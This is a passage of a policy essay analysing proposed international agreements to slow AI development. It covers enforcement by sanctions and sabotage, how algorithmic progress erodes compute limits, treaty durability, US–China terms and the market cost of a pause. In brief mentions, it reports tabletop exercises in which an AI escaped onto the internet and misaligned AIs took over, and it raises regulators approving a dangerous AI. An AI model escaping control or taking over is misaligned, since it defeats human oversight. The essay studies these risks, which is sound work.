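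Paying researchers to stay seems the most promising of these, since a few thousand generous salaries cost little compared with data centers. Arresting researchers who leave works only if they later enter a member country or one that extradites. Travel restrictions would be hard to apply to such an international workforce. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) remark in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even a secret American project to build superintelligence would need a large number of Chinese nationals. But a researcher who moves to a country with few chips can't run large experiments, so chip controls also reduce the damage from emigration.

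### How members could hold outsiders back

MIRI would begin by making membership attractive. Countries that join could use the members' computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. These benefits may well be enough for a country that mainly wants cheap access to good AI, but they are much less likely to satisfy a government that wants superintelligence for military reasons. MIRI acknowledges that companies outside the agreement would lobby against joining, because they could make enormous profits and wouldn't have to pay for the damage if something went wrong.

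Export controls have the best record of limiting compute, having helped hold China to about a tenth of the world total. They have done less to hold back China's models, which remain only months behind the leading models, and smugglers have got around some of the controls. The controls also gave China a reason to develop its own chips. Most countries outside a US–China agreement would be in a weaker position than China is today, because they have no company like Huawei and would have no other great power willing to supply them.

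MIRI would add trade sanctions and ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. It uses North Korea as an example of how the world punishes a country that ignores such rules. But North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so the example is not very encouraging. A large economy could also retaliate against sanctions, and members that trade heavily with it might refuse to take part.

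The remaining option is force. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of it already restrains the great powers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, if one country tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the AI. Countries don't try because they know their rivals would rather disable the project than wait.

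A rival could respond in steps, first spying on the developers, then secretly corrupting training runs, then openly attacking data centers or their power plants with cyberweapons. After that it could bomb data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hiding from such attacks is difficult, because a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and saboteurs could strike during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other about these steps in advance, build data centers away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only serves ordinary customers.

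They have little faith in a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the dangerous abilities that would trigger one and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think countries keep such promises only under threat of force. MIRI's agreement includes a similar threat. Members would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A country that left would remain a target if it raced for superintelligence.

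An attack could start a war, as Katzke and Futerman had warned a few months earlier. A government might decide that a limited strike on data centers was less risky than letting a rival finish, and expect the fighting to stay limited. It could be wrong, especially if the rival had nuclear weapons. Members may therefore hesitate to attack a country like Russia, even if they would readily sabotage a smaller one.

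To sabotage a project, members would also have to find it and agree on when to attack. Progress toward superintelligence may be gradual, so they could disagree for months about whether a project had gone too far. Satellites can find a huge data center, but 5,000 chips fit into an ordinary one. If better methods let smaller clusters do more, attackers would have to find more and smaller sites. Saboteurs have attacked Iran's nuclear program repeatedly, which suggests that each attack delayed it somewhat without ending it.

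Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff "is not meant to persist for decades". They expect it to push countries toward inspections and a more stable arrangement, so even its advocates don't propose using it to hold outsiders back for as long as MIRI's halt might need. An agreement could also fail long before an outsider caught up. MIRI warns that members with their own chips may join the race as soon as they doubt anyone can stop the outsider.

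## How fast would better algorithms and chips wear the limits away?

A shortage of compute mainly holds back covert projects and countries outside an agreement, but it holds them back less every year as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. A limit that is strict when governments sign it can therefore be loose ten years later, even if nobody breaks it.

If governments limit the number of calculations in a training run, better algorithms weaken the limit, but faster chips only finish the permitted run sooner. If governments limit the number of chips in a data center or the data center's cost, both weaken the limit. A country that can still buy new chips also gains from both, while a covert project that can't replace its chips gains only from better algorithms.

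### Three times less compute a year, or sixty?

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to pretrain a model of a given ability had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Most later estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of ability, its author drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. Compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on an average using weights the author chose. After considering other studies, the author expected compute to fall about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

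Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. This is only the author's view, and the author says the guess might change from day to day.

The ranges are wide because the data are poor. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and models master most benchmarks too quickly for a long trend to appear. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that pace lasted a year, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall more than 200-million-fold. Comparing models several years apart gives a more believable estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies an improvement of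 two- to fivefold a year.

The highest estimates also include gains from copying existing models, which a slowdown would partly remove. They measure how quickly developers can match an ability that someone else's model already has, partly through distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. The first project to build a superintelligence would have no existing one to distill. Tenfold a year may be a fair rate for an outsider copying existing models, but something nearer threefold seems more plausible for a project trying to go beyond them.

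Most of these estimates predate the acceleration of 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's record of its pretrained models' loss, which measures how badly they predict unseen text. Since about February 2026, loss has fallen seven times faster than in the years before. The faster fall isn't a direct measure of better methods, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute.

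gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and unused compute at once. If so, the jump says little about how fast methods will improve in the long run. If AI is speeding up the research, even tenfold a year could soon be too low.

### Why the 13-fold fall in price is a different number

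In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (September 2026) found that the cost for an AI to reach a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. This is not a rate of algorithmic progress, though it is easy to mistake for one. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

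That is the price of running a finished model, not of training one. The price can fall while the compute needed for training rises, because a company can train a small model for longer so that customers can run it cheaply.

The price also depends on hardware costs and profit margins. The price of achieving a given score falls about 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium until competitors catch up. A commenter on their article points out that investors are also covering the companies' large losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall.

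*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove these effects by using only open models, where competition distorts prices less, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that an improvement of about threefold a year remains, and lists this alongside the estimate by Ho and colleagues and Amodei's guess of fourfold. The numbers are close, but one concerns the cost of running models and another the compute for training them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

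Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that estimates of how fast AI prices are falling can vary greatly with the method used. Over 2025 and 2026, the price of using the same model fell by about 10% a year. After an adjustment for quality, prices roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models write much more text before answering.

Chips improve more slowly than algorithms. Roodman and Bye write that the price of AI has fallen six times faster than the price of compute. They must mean the rates on a logarithmic scale, since dividing AI's 13-fold yearly price drop by their corresponding figures for batteries or electricity would imply that those prices were rising. On that reading, compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper a year.

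Newer chips can be more useful than their rated speed suggests. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold. If a project has obtained new chips, inspectors who estimate its hidden stock in H100 equivalents could therefore underestimate how many AI researchers it can run.

### How long until a small cluster is enough?

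Suppose the requirement gets f times smaller every year. After t years, it is fᵗ times smaller, and a small cluster suffices once that equals its original shortfall:

years until a small cluster suffices = ln(required compute / available compute) / ln(f)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The covert project in AI 2040 starts with about one two-hundredth of the compute that the world uses for AI research, so a 200-fold shortfall is a convenient example. The table also includes shortfalls of 30-fold and 10,000-fold, the latter being the ratio of a million chips to a hundred.

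| Shortfall at the start | Requirement falls 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | 8 years | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 200-fold | 13 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 10,000-fold | 23 years | 8 years | 4 years |

The rate of progress in algorithms and chips matters more than the size of the shortfall. If progress were threefold a year, inspectors who found nine tenths of the hidden chips would gain only about two years. Slowing progress to 1.5-fold a year would add eight years to the time needed to make up a 200-fold shortfall.

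The same 200-fold shortfall gave 62 years under the AI Futures Project's rule for how research slows with less compute. That rule assumes the covert project makes one year's worth of ordinary progress by itself, while the formula assumes everyone else does the research and the covert project just uses the results. The real wait should be nearer the formula's figure if developers elsewhere keep finding and publishing better methods, and nearer 62 years if research stops almost everywhere.

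Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would require, so the shortfall is a guess. The formula counts only one successful training run. If a project needed ten times as much compute to cover experiments and failed attempts, its shortfall would rise from 200-fold to 2,000-fold, and with threefold improvement a year it would wait seven years instead of five. Running the model after training also takes compute, although a cluster large enough to train a model can usually run it.

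The available compute can also change. If the project could replace its chips each year with ones 1.5 times better, it would need three and a half years rather than five. If instead a fifth of its remaining chips failed every year, it would need six.

The formula assumes a constant rate, but an agreement could lower it by restricting research or compute, and AI systems that do research could raise it.

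### How far would MIRI have to lower its limit?

Scher and colleagues propose two limits on training. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and anyone using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and be monitored. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict by current standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many calculations, and Grok 4 took 500 times as many, according to a speculative estimate.

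If methods kept improving threefold a year, a permitted training run could match DeepSeek-R1 after 15 months and Grok 4 after just under six years. At tenfold a year, those times would fall to seven months and just under three years. The faster rate may apply here, since developers would be catching up with models that already exist. Scher and colleagues accept that better methods and data weaken a fixed limit, and they expect models trained at the limit to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

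The authorities could therefore lower the limits. According to MIRI, the agreement's technical body could change them immediately if waiting would endanger security, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the governing council objected.

Lowering the limit on training would work for only a few years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the technical body would have to cut the upper limit from 10²⁴ calculations to 10²² after about four years to hold the ability of permitted models constant. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would have to do so after two. A run of 10²⁴ calculations keeps 1,000 H100 chips busy for about a month, which inspectors have a fair chance of noticing. A run of 10²² takes a single server with eight such chips about five weeks. Inspectors can't watch every server in the world, so a limit on training would no longer be practical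 by itself.

This is a strong reason to restrict research too. The proposed agreement would ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors inside selected organizations. Governments would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

One of MIRI's researchers guesses that stopping the top 500 researchers would cut algorithmic progress to a third of its speed. If so, making up a 200-fold shortfall would take 14 years instead of five, assuming methods now improve threefold a year, or seven years instead of two, assuming they improve tenfold. The effect would be smaller if AI systems did some of the missing researchers' work.

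### Should the research be public or secret?

AI 2040 would require companies to publish their research, which makes new discoveries less profitable. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues instead that the best way to slow a field is to stop people from giving their discoveries away, because most technological progress over the last 200 years came from such sharing. For example, Google published the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on it.

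Under this proposal, only researchers with security clearance could learn advanced methods, and spreading them would be a serious crime. American and Chinese officials would work permanently in each other's laboratories. The commenter cites long-standing American restrictions on military radar and nuclear weapons research as evidence that such rules can last.

An AI 2040 author replied that secrecy would have some benefits but would probably also make it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous AI is and whether a developer's safety case is sound. The author was open to stricter rules if they had enough political support and someone found a way to limit these harms.

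Suppose methods now improve threefold a year. If compulsory publication halved that speed, a covert project that read everything would need about ten years to close a 200-fold gap. The wait would be the same if secrecy left the speed unchanged but kept half of each year's progress from the covert project. So a plan that publishes everything has to slow everyone's research enough to offset the help it gives cheaters.

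Lower profits alone probably couldn't do this, so secrecy seems the better way to slow progress. But secrecy is less useful against China or the United States, because each would learn the other's methods under the proposed arrangement and could use them in a covert project.

### Does research slow down when compute is scarce?

Limits on chips might slow algorithmic progress even without rules restricting algorithmic research. Plan A*, the variant of AI 2040 that restricts compute, depends on this effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, provides the best evidence for it. Training efficiency rose an estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and they tried to explain this gain by testing how much the main innovations contributed in small models. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimate that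 others from the literature add less than another tenfold.

Together these gains come to less than 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year over eleven years, compared with 2.5-fold a year for the full estimate. Someone who could train only very small models would therefore have seen roughly the slowest rate in the table above.

Much of the remaining gain appears only in larger models. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this trend continued to 10²³ calculations, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the same research, attributes less than 10% of the total gain to innovations that work equally well at every scale.

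Progress that looked like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have come mostly from a few discoveries whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An agreement that stopped this growth would also stop the gains that come from using old discoveries at a larger scale.

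The evidence has two important weaknesses. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ calculations, so the conclusion about 10²³ extends the trend by a factor of 100,000. The experiments also didn't test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI's author thinks may explain much of the gains. Models improved in the year before the article without much growth in training compute, and better data explain this more easily than scale does. A limit on chips would probably slow progress from better data less, although producing artificial training data takes compute too.

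Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the effect of constant compute to be small, because companies probably measure their progress over short periods in which compute grows only a little. In Davidson's invented example, a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model that would have needed 10²⁶ with the previous year's methods, a gain of about threefold. At the previous year's scale of 10²⁵, the new methods might reduce the calculations needed by a factor of only 2.5. Lowering the gain from 3 to 2.5 in the formula adds only one year to the five.

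But Davidson is discussing an intelligence explosion in which companies keep all their chips. A slowdown could take away most of their research compute. They would then lose the large experiments that show which ideas work, and many methods that look good in small tests fail at scale. Cutting research compute to a tenth would stretch the five years to 29 under the AI Futures Project's rule, or to 15 under the square-root rule in Gan's model.

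Either would be a much stronger brake than constant compute, but AI 2040 gives most of it up by adding so many chips.

When a method works only at large scale, that protects much better against misuse by a university department than by a government with a large hidden stock of chips. A covert project with 500,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed could do about 6 × 10²⁷ calculations a year. That is more than ten times the estimate for training Grok 4, and enough to use methods that need large scale.

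### What if regulators can only halve the speed?

A commenter on AI 2040 thinks regulators could achieve at most a twofold slowing, and even that would only double the waits in the table. If methods improve threefold a year, the wait for a 200-fold shortfall would rise from five years to ten, which is about what AI 2040 needs. If they improve tenfold a year, it would rise from two years to less than five, and the plan would fail without another way to slow progress. The objection is therefore serious mainly if methods improve much faster than threefold a year.

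One reply is to combine several measures. If regulators halved the speed and a shortage of compute halved it again, the wait would be 19 years at threefold and nine years at tenfold. That is optimistic, because both measures work partly by preventing the same large experiments. An AI 2040 plan with abundant chips also couldn't count on the halving from a compute shortage.

Another possibility is to limit the results of training rather than its inputs. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure for pacing AI development. Better pretraining methods or chips can't weaken a limit on loss, because a model that predicts text too well breaks the limit no matter how little compute was used to train it.

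However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward it for doing tasks well. Ivanov estimates how much progress would get around the limit this way in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, scores on a broad index of ability have risen about half as fast as they have at the open-weight frontier.

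A limit on loss could then at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading closed models. Ivanov isn't sure it does. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so the effect may be smaller.

### Could a breakthrough make modest hardware enough?

The formula describes steady progress, but methods can also improve suddenly. The commenter who favors secrecy thinks researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough for superhuman AI on modest hardware. If one discovery made training 100 times as efficient, a 200-fold shortfall would become twofold, and progress of threefold a year would close the rest in about seven months. For illustration, a 1% chance of such a discovery each year gives about a 10% chance over a decade, and a 5% chance each year gives about 40%.

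Past breakthroughs are somewhat reassuring. Developers with the most compute gained the most from the transformer, for example, while very small models improved relatively little. If the next breakthrough is similar, a few chips still won't be enough. But this inference rests on a handful of innovations, and researchers who can't get more chips would have a stronger incentive to look for methods that don't need them.

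Another commenter replied that a model must be large to be very capable, however efficiently it learns, but withdrew the claim after noticing how much hardware AI developers would already have under AI 2040.

Keeping the discovery secret might not help much either. One participant in the discussion asked what would stop the United States and China from using it in covert projects if their inspectors had seen it in each other's laboratories. The commenter who favors secrecy replied that it would be better if only those two governments had the algorithm, but still put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95%. On this view, restrictions on research gain time only until someone makes the discovery.

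## Would governments and markets keep to a slowdown for ten years?

Limits on chips and research last only as long as governments enforce them, and the leaders who sign an agreement probably won't be the ones who have to keep it. AI 2040 describes an agreement that lasts from 2029 to 2040. During that time, Americans will elect a president in 2032 and 2036 and a new Congress five times, and Xi Jinping will turn 87.

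### How long have nuclear agreements lasted?

Scott Alexander based his advice to finish "within a decade or two" on START, New START and the Iran nuclear deal. The table adds four other well-known agreements, which make the record look better. It counts years from the date each agreement came into force.

| Agreement | In force | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since March 1970 | 56 years so far | Still in force, though North Korea left in 2003 |
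| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | October 1972 to June 2002 | 30 years | The US left to build missile defenses |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since March 1975 | 51 years so far | Still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | June 1988 to August 2019 | 31 years | The US left after accusing Russia of violations |
| START | December 1994 to December 2009 | 15 years | Expired on schedule |
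| New START | February 2011 to February 2026 | 15 years, the last three under suspension | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it later expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 to May 2018 | 2 years | The US left under a new president |

Six of the seven lasted more than ten years, so a ten-year agreement isn't hopeless. The way some of them ended is more worrying.

Russia suspended New START because it no longer wanted American inspectors at its facilities, according to Chatham House's *The US and Russia*. Russia said it would still respect the limits on warheads, and the United States could check this roughly by satellite, because missile silos are hard to hide. But satellites can't show what a data center is computing, so an AI agreement would lose most of its value as soon as it lost its inspectors.

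The dispute behind the suspension was more about Ukraine than warheads. Messmer (2026), in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*, also blames growing international tensions for the loss of arms control agreements. Diplomats used to keep arms control separate from other disputes, but Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* describes how this became harder, partly because the United States suspended its strategic dialogue with Russia in 2022.

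An AI agreement could end the same way. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo gives the example of a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI. The two countries at war would stop showing each other their AI research. Each would then suspect the other of racing to superintelligence, and both would start racing again.

The ABM Treaty is probably the closest of the seven to an AI slowdown, because it held back a technology that one side later decided it wanted. George W. Bush withdrew the US from it to build missile defenses, and Chatham House dates the decline of nuclear arms control between the US and Russia to that decision. According to Deep Cuts, Russian experts say their country responded with new weapons for striking back after an attack. The treaty survived for three decades partly because missile defenses didn't work very well for most of that time, whereas AI already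 works and both governments want more of it.

The Iran deal is the only one that failed within ten years, and it was also the easiest to leave. Barack Obama concluded it as a political agreement without a Senate vote, and Donald Trump ended American participation in 2018. A president alarmed about AI might also be tempted to make a political agreement, because a formal treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. But a treaty is only somewhat harder to leave. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty with six months' notice and without asking the Senate.

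### What the treaties can't tell us about AI

The seven agreements aren't a random sample. Those that have ended lasted between 2 and 31 years, while those still in force have all lasted more than 50. The list also leaves out proposed agreements that never came into force, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The plan resembles an AI slowdown more than START does. The investor Peter McCluskey, who wrote *Plan A by AI 2040*, thinks it "wasn't hopelessly far from working", but the Soviet Union rejected it, and the first limits on the two countries' nuclear arsenals came 26 years later.

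A treaty can also stay in force while a member breaks it. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for more than 50 years, but the Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons program, which Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. If a country secretly broke an AI agreement in the same way, the slowdown would fail long before anyone found out.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a better record, but it requires less of most of its members. Few of them were about to build nuclear weapons, and the treaty lets the five countries that already had them keep them. It is therefore a more encouraging precedent for countries with few AI chips than for the United States and China, which would have to slow AI development already under way.

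The United States and China have never had a treaty with each other that limits their main weapons. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, notes that the large nuclear agreements were mostly between Washington and Moscow. China usually stayed out but kept its forces small enough not to upset the balance. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the end of New START as the end of an outdated two-country model, according to the *Annotated Bibliography* (2026) from CGSR, a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

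It isn't clear what would get China to join a slowdown. *Post New START* (2026), a presentation from Harvard's Belfer Center, poses a scenario in which the United States wants limits on China's nuclear weapons in 2027. China doesn't want a treaty that formally makes it inferior, and it would like limits on American missile defenses, which the United States refuses. China did join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, as one of the five countries with the right to keep nuclear weapons. Equal status may therefore matter a great deal to China.

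Nuclear limits also required countries to give up relatively little, because another thousand warheads add little when two countries can already destroy each other. Cold War leaders accepted limits because they expected an unrestrained race to be economically devastating and to increase the risk of unintended escalation, according to Chatham House. Many investors expect AI to bring economic gains instead, and the profits that companies give up during a slowdown would grow every year. A government that believed superintelligence might kill everyone would have a stronger reason for restraint than Cold War leaders had, but it would have to keep believing this for ten years.

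### About an even chance of surviving until 2040

Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project gives its own agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, which is about 6% a year at a constant rate. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, an AI 2040 author puts the chance that the agreement dissolves or becomes significantly degraded before 2040 at "more like 50%".

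The 48% estimate covers both the collapse of an agreement and its impairment. An agreement gains no more time once it collapses, but it might if it is only impaired. If inspectors lost access to a few sites, the remaining limits could still slow most companies for years. So the chance that the slowdown ends completely within ten years should be lower than 48%, though it's unclear by how much.

The estimate may also be too optimistic. It comes from the people who designed the plan, and in their scenario the American government makes only good decisions. If the 48% depends on the same assumption, an ordinary government would probably do worse. The treaties in the table did better, but their task was easier.

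Kokotajlo considers a breakdown of the deal the second most likely way for Plan A to fail. He worries more that regulators will mistake a dangerous AI for a safe one and approve it, most likely in the early years, when they have little experience. The essay *What Plan A Cannot Verify* lists similar failures from one of AI 2040's appendices, including regulators who defer too much to companies and a leader who decides to move ahead and dares the world to object. If regulators defer too much, the slowdown might fail while every government is still keeping the agreement.

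Kokotajlo's choice of plan also depends on how long he thinks agreements can last. He told 80,000 Hours that if he became convinced countries can make stable deals lasting decades, that would be a strong argument for something much closer to a shutdown.

### New presidents and fading fear

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In about ten of them, the United States and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A at the start. These went much better on average than the others, but in roughly two of them a new American administration ended the slowdown.

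In the version Kokotajlo describes, governments restricted compute without opening up the research. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment researchers had made little progress after a couple of years. The new administration then lifted the restrictions, developers moved quickly to superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. The two cases illustrate a problem that any agreement would have, since a president who inherits a costly policy will want to know what it has achieved. But two cases out of ten in a game don't establish how likely this outcome is.

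Fear of AI may also fade. In about four of the 100 exercises, governments agreed to shut down most AI development because an AI had escaped onto the internet. Each exercise ended too early to show how long the agreement would last. An escaped AI is a good reason to sign, but a successful slowdown prevents the disasters that would keep people afraid. After eight years without a disaster, people who always thought the danger was exaggerated could easily argue that they had been right.

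Tom Davidson writes in *Plan A's Problem With Dry Tinder* that presidents will change and popular support for a pause may wane. Some people who follow AI closely aren't frightened to begin with. One commenter on the article thinks there is "currently no visibly approaching fire", because today's models learn deep new skills too slowly.

Zvi uses the COVID-19 pandemic to argue that what is politically possible can change quickly, and so an AI agreement could come suddenly. In 2020, governments closed businesses and handed out trillions of dollars, which would have seemed impossible a few months earlier. The pandemic also fits Davidson's worry, because most countries dropped their lockdowns within two or three years, when people were tired of them and less afraid.

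Fading public fear of AI would be a bigger problem for the full halt MIRI proposes than for Plan A, the slowdown in AI 2040. Plan A lets AI improve until the mid-2030s, so people would keep seeing new abilities and probably new accidents. Small incidents could remind voters why the limits exist. Under a full halt, the same models would stay in use for years and become familiar.

### Could the same terms satisfy Beijing and Washington?

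Friedman thinks AI 2040 wrongly assumes that a shared danger is enough for the United States and China to agree on a workable deal. The plan gives China access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and a place near the frontier. These concessions would make the deal attractive to China but unacceptable to the United States. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to China like an attempt to contain it.

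The numbers in Davidson's article show how much Washington would have to accept:

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Share in 2040 under Plan A | 35% | 20% | 45% |

The United States would go from having ten times China's compute to having less than twice as much. Kokotajlo is right that it would keep its lead in compute throughout, but it would also have to publish the algorithms that make up much of the rest of its lead. He considers this a smaller concession than it sounds because he thinks China is probably getting the algorithms anyway, as AI Frontiers also says.

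Friedman also doubts that understanding the danger would make Chinese leaders want the deal. They might still prefer weaker AI that they control themselves. The Communist Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its security, and it uses technology to manage society. A deal that opens Chinese laboratories to foreign inspectors and limits military development would threaten both.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the alternative to a deal is terrible for China. The AI 2040 team expects Chinese leaders to realize this as AI becomes more powerful and the United States stays ahead. A critic of the AI Futures Project isn't convinced, because China already leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and much else. A confident country eight months behind in AI might not think it needs a deal. An AI 2040 author replied that if China did catch up, the United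 States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind usually does.

This reply explains fairly well why somebody would propose negotiations, but less well why they would keep to an agreement for ten years, because the side that is behind can change. Plan A is meant to let other countries catch up, so by the same reasoning, China's need for the agreement would shrink as the plan succeeded. Gan's model also suggests that catching up would weaken the agreement, since cheating becomes hard to deter sooner when the two countries are evenly matched. But equality might make both sides more cautious, because neither could be confident of winning a race.

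Zvi reports a related objection from another commentator, Yishan, who thinks China might accept equality with the United States but never a deal that locks in American superiority. Zvi grants that if Yishan is right, there may be no terms both countries would accept. He still thinks a deal is possible in an emergency, because both countries would gain so much from it and because many peace agreements looked impossible before they were signed.

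The parties to a slowdown agreement need a way to settle disagreements. In AI 2040, when a Chinese company comes close to AI that learns on the job, Chinese regulators think it is fine and American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi, and they bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The same critic of the AI Futures Project points out that agreements usually exist to replace this kind of bargaining with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does. Without rules, the parties would have no options between arguing and destroying each other's data centers.

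An AI 2040 author answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose and that even a loose arrangement would be better than the current one, and invited critics to propose something better. Better rules would probably help, but the World Trade Organization also shows their limits. Its appeals body stopped hearing new cases in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges.

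Friedman would start much smaller, with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions each side can take back, outside help with disputes, and laws that can survive a change of leadership. An agreement built this way would probably last longer than one a frightened president and Xi signed within a few months, but it would take years to slow AI by much. That would be too late if AI research becomes fully automated around the end of 2028, as Kokotajlo expects. If full automation takes until the late 2030s, Friedman's approach looks much better than Plan A.

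The two governments would also need continued cooperation from the other countries in the chip supply chain. Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each to bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and a share of the profits. Within the United States, a president can't simply command the companies, because Congress controls federal spending, courts protect property rights, and states have influence over energy and construction.

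### What would a pause cost investors?

In May 2026, McCluskey estimated the cost of a pause, partly to predict how much political opposition it would meet. In his main example, an international agency limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI progresses at a fifth of its normal speed. His median estimate is that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would immediately lose 27.8% of its value, or about $20 trillion. A year later it would still be down 17.6%.

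| Type of company | Fall at the start of the pause | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 69% | 64% |
| Chip companies | 56% | 50% |
| Companies that sell AI applications | 44% | 34% |
| Large cloud and technology companies | 34% | 24% |
| All other companies | 12% | Less than 1% |

The length of a pause makes little difference to the initial fall in the stock market. In McCluskey's model, the fall is 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one. The fear of a crash is therefore mainly an obstacle to starting a slowdown. If a government had already accepted the crash, promising a longer pause would make it only slightly worse.

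The losses would also become more concentrated. At the start, about a fifth of the lost value would belong to companies outside the AI sectors, but after a year about 98% of the remaining loss would be in the AI sectors. Most people and companies would then have little reason to demand an end to the pause, while a few very large companies and their shareholders would have a very strong one. Such groups are often good at lobbying. Davidson gives the example of Nvidia, which has already persuaded the US government to relax export controls on its chips.

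AI companies have also committed to buying computing power years in advance. They would still have to pay for it during a slowdown, so even a company that supported the limits in principle might soon ask for exemptions.

The revenue that AI companies give up grows over time. In McCluskey's model of a two-year pause, AI revenue falls slightly in 2028 and then grows by about a third a year, but its shortfall compared with no pause widens from $0.6 trillion in 2028 to $57 trillion by 2037. Most of the later shortfall comes from his assumption that regulators let AI progress at only half speed after the pause, which makes the estimate more relevant to a ten-year slowdown.

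These long-range numbers are very rough. McCluskey assumes that, if there were no pause, the whole economy would be growing by 30% a year by 2040, and he calls some of his assumptions fairly arbitrary. His model also gives an "implied" loss of about $840 trillion for the AI sector, more than eleven times the value he assumes for the entire S&P 500. The estimate of the initial fall is more plausible, and it stays between about 19% and 36% across the alternative assumptions he tested.

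McCluskey expects losses of this size to create only moderate political pressure to weaken a pause. The pressure may be greater than that, because many Americans have retirement savings in the stock market and a president who had just caused a 28% fall would face voters within four years. But the market would have recovered more than a third of the loss after one year, and the next president couldn't blame the remaining limits for a crash that was already over.

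### Would growth keep people happy?

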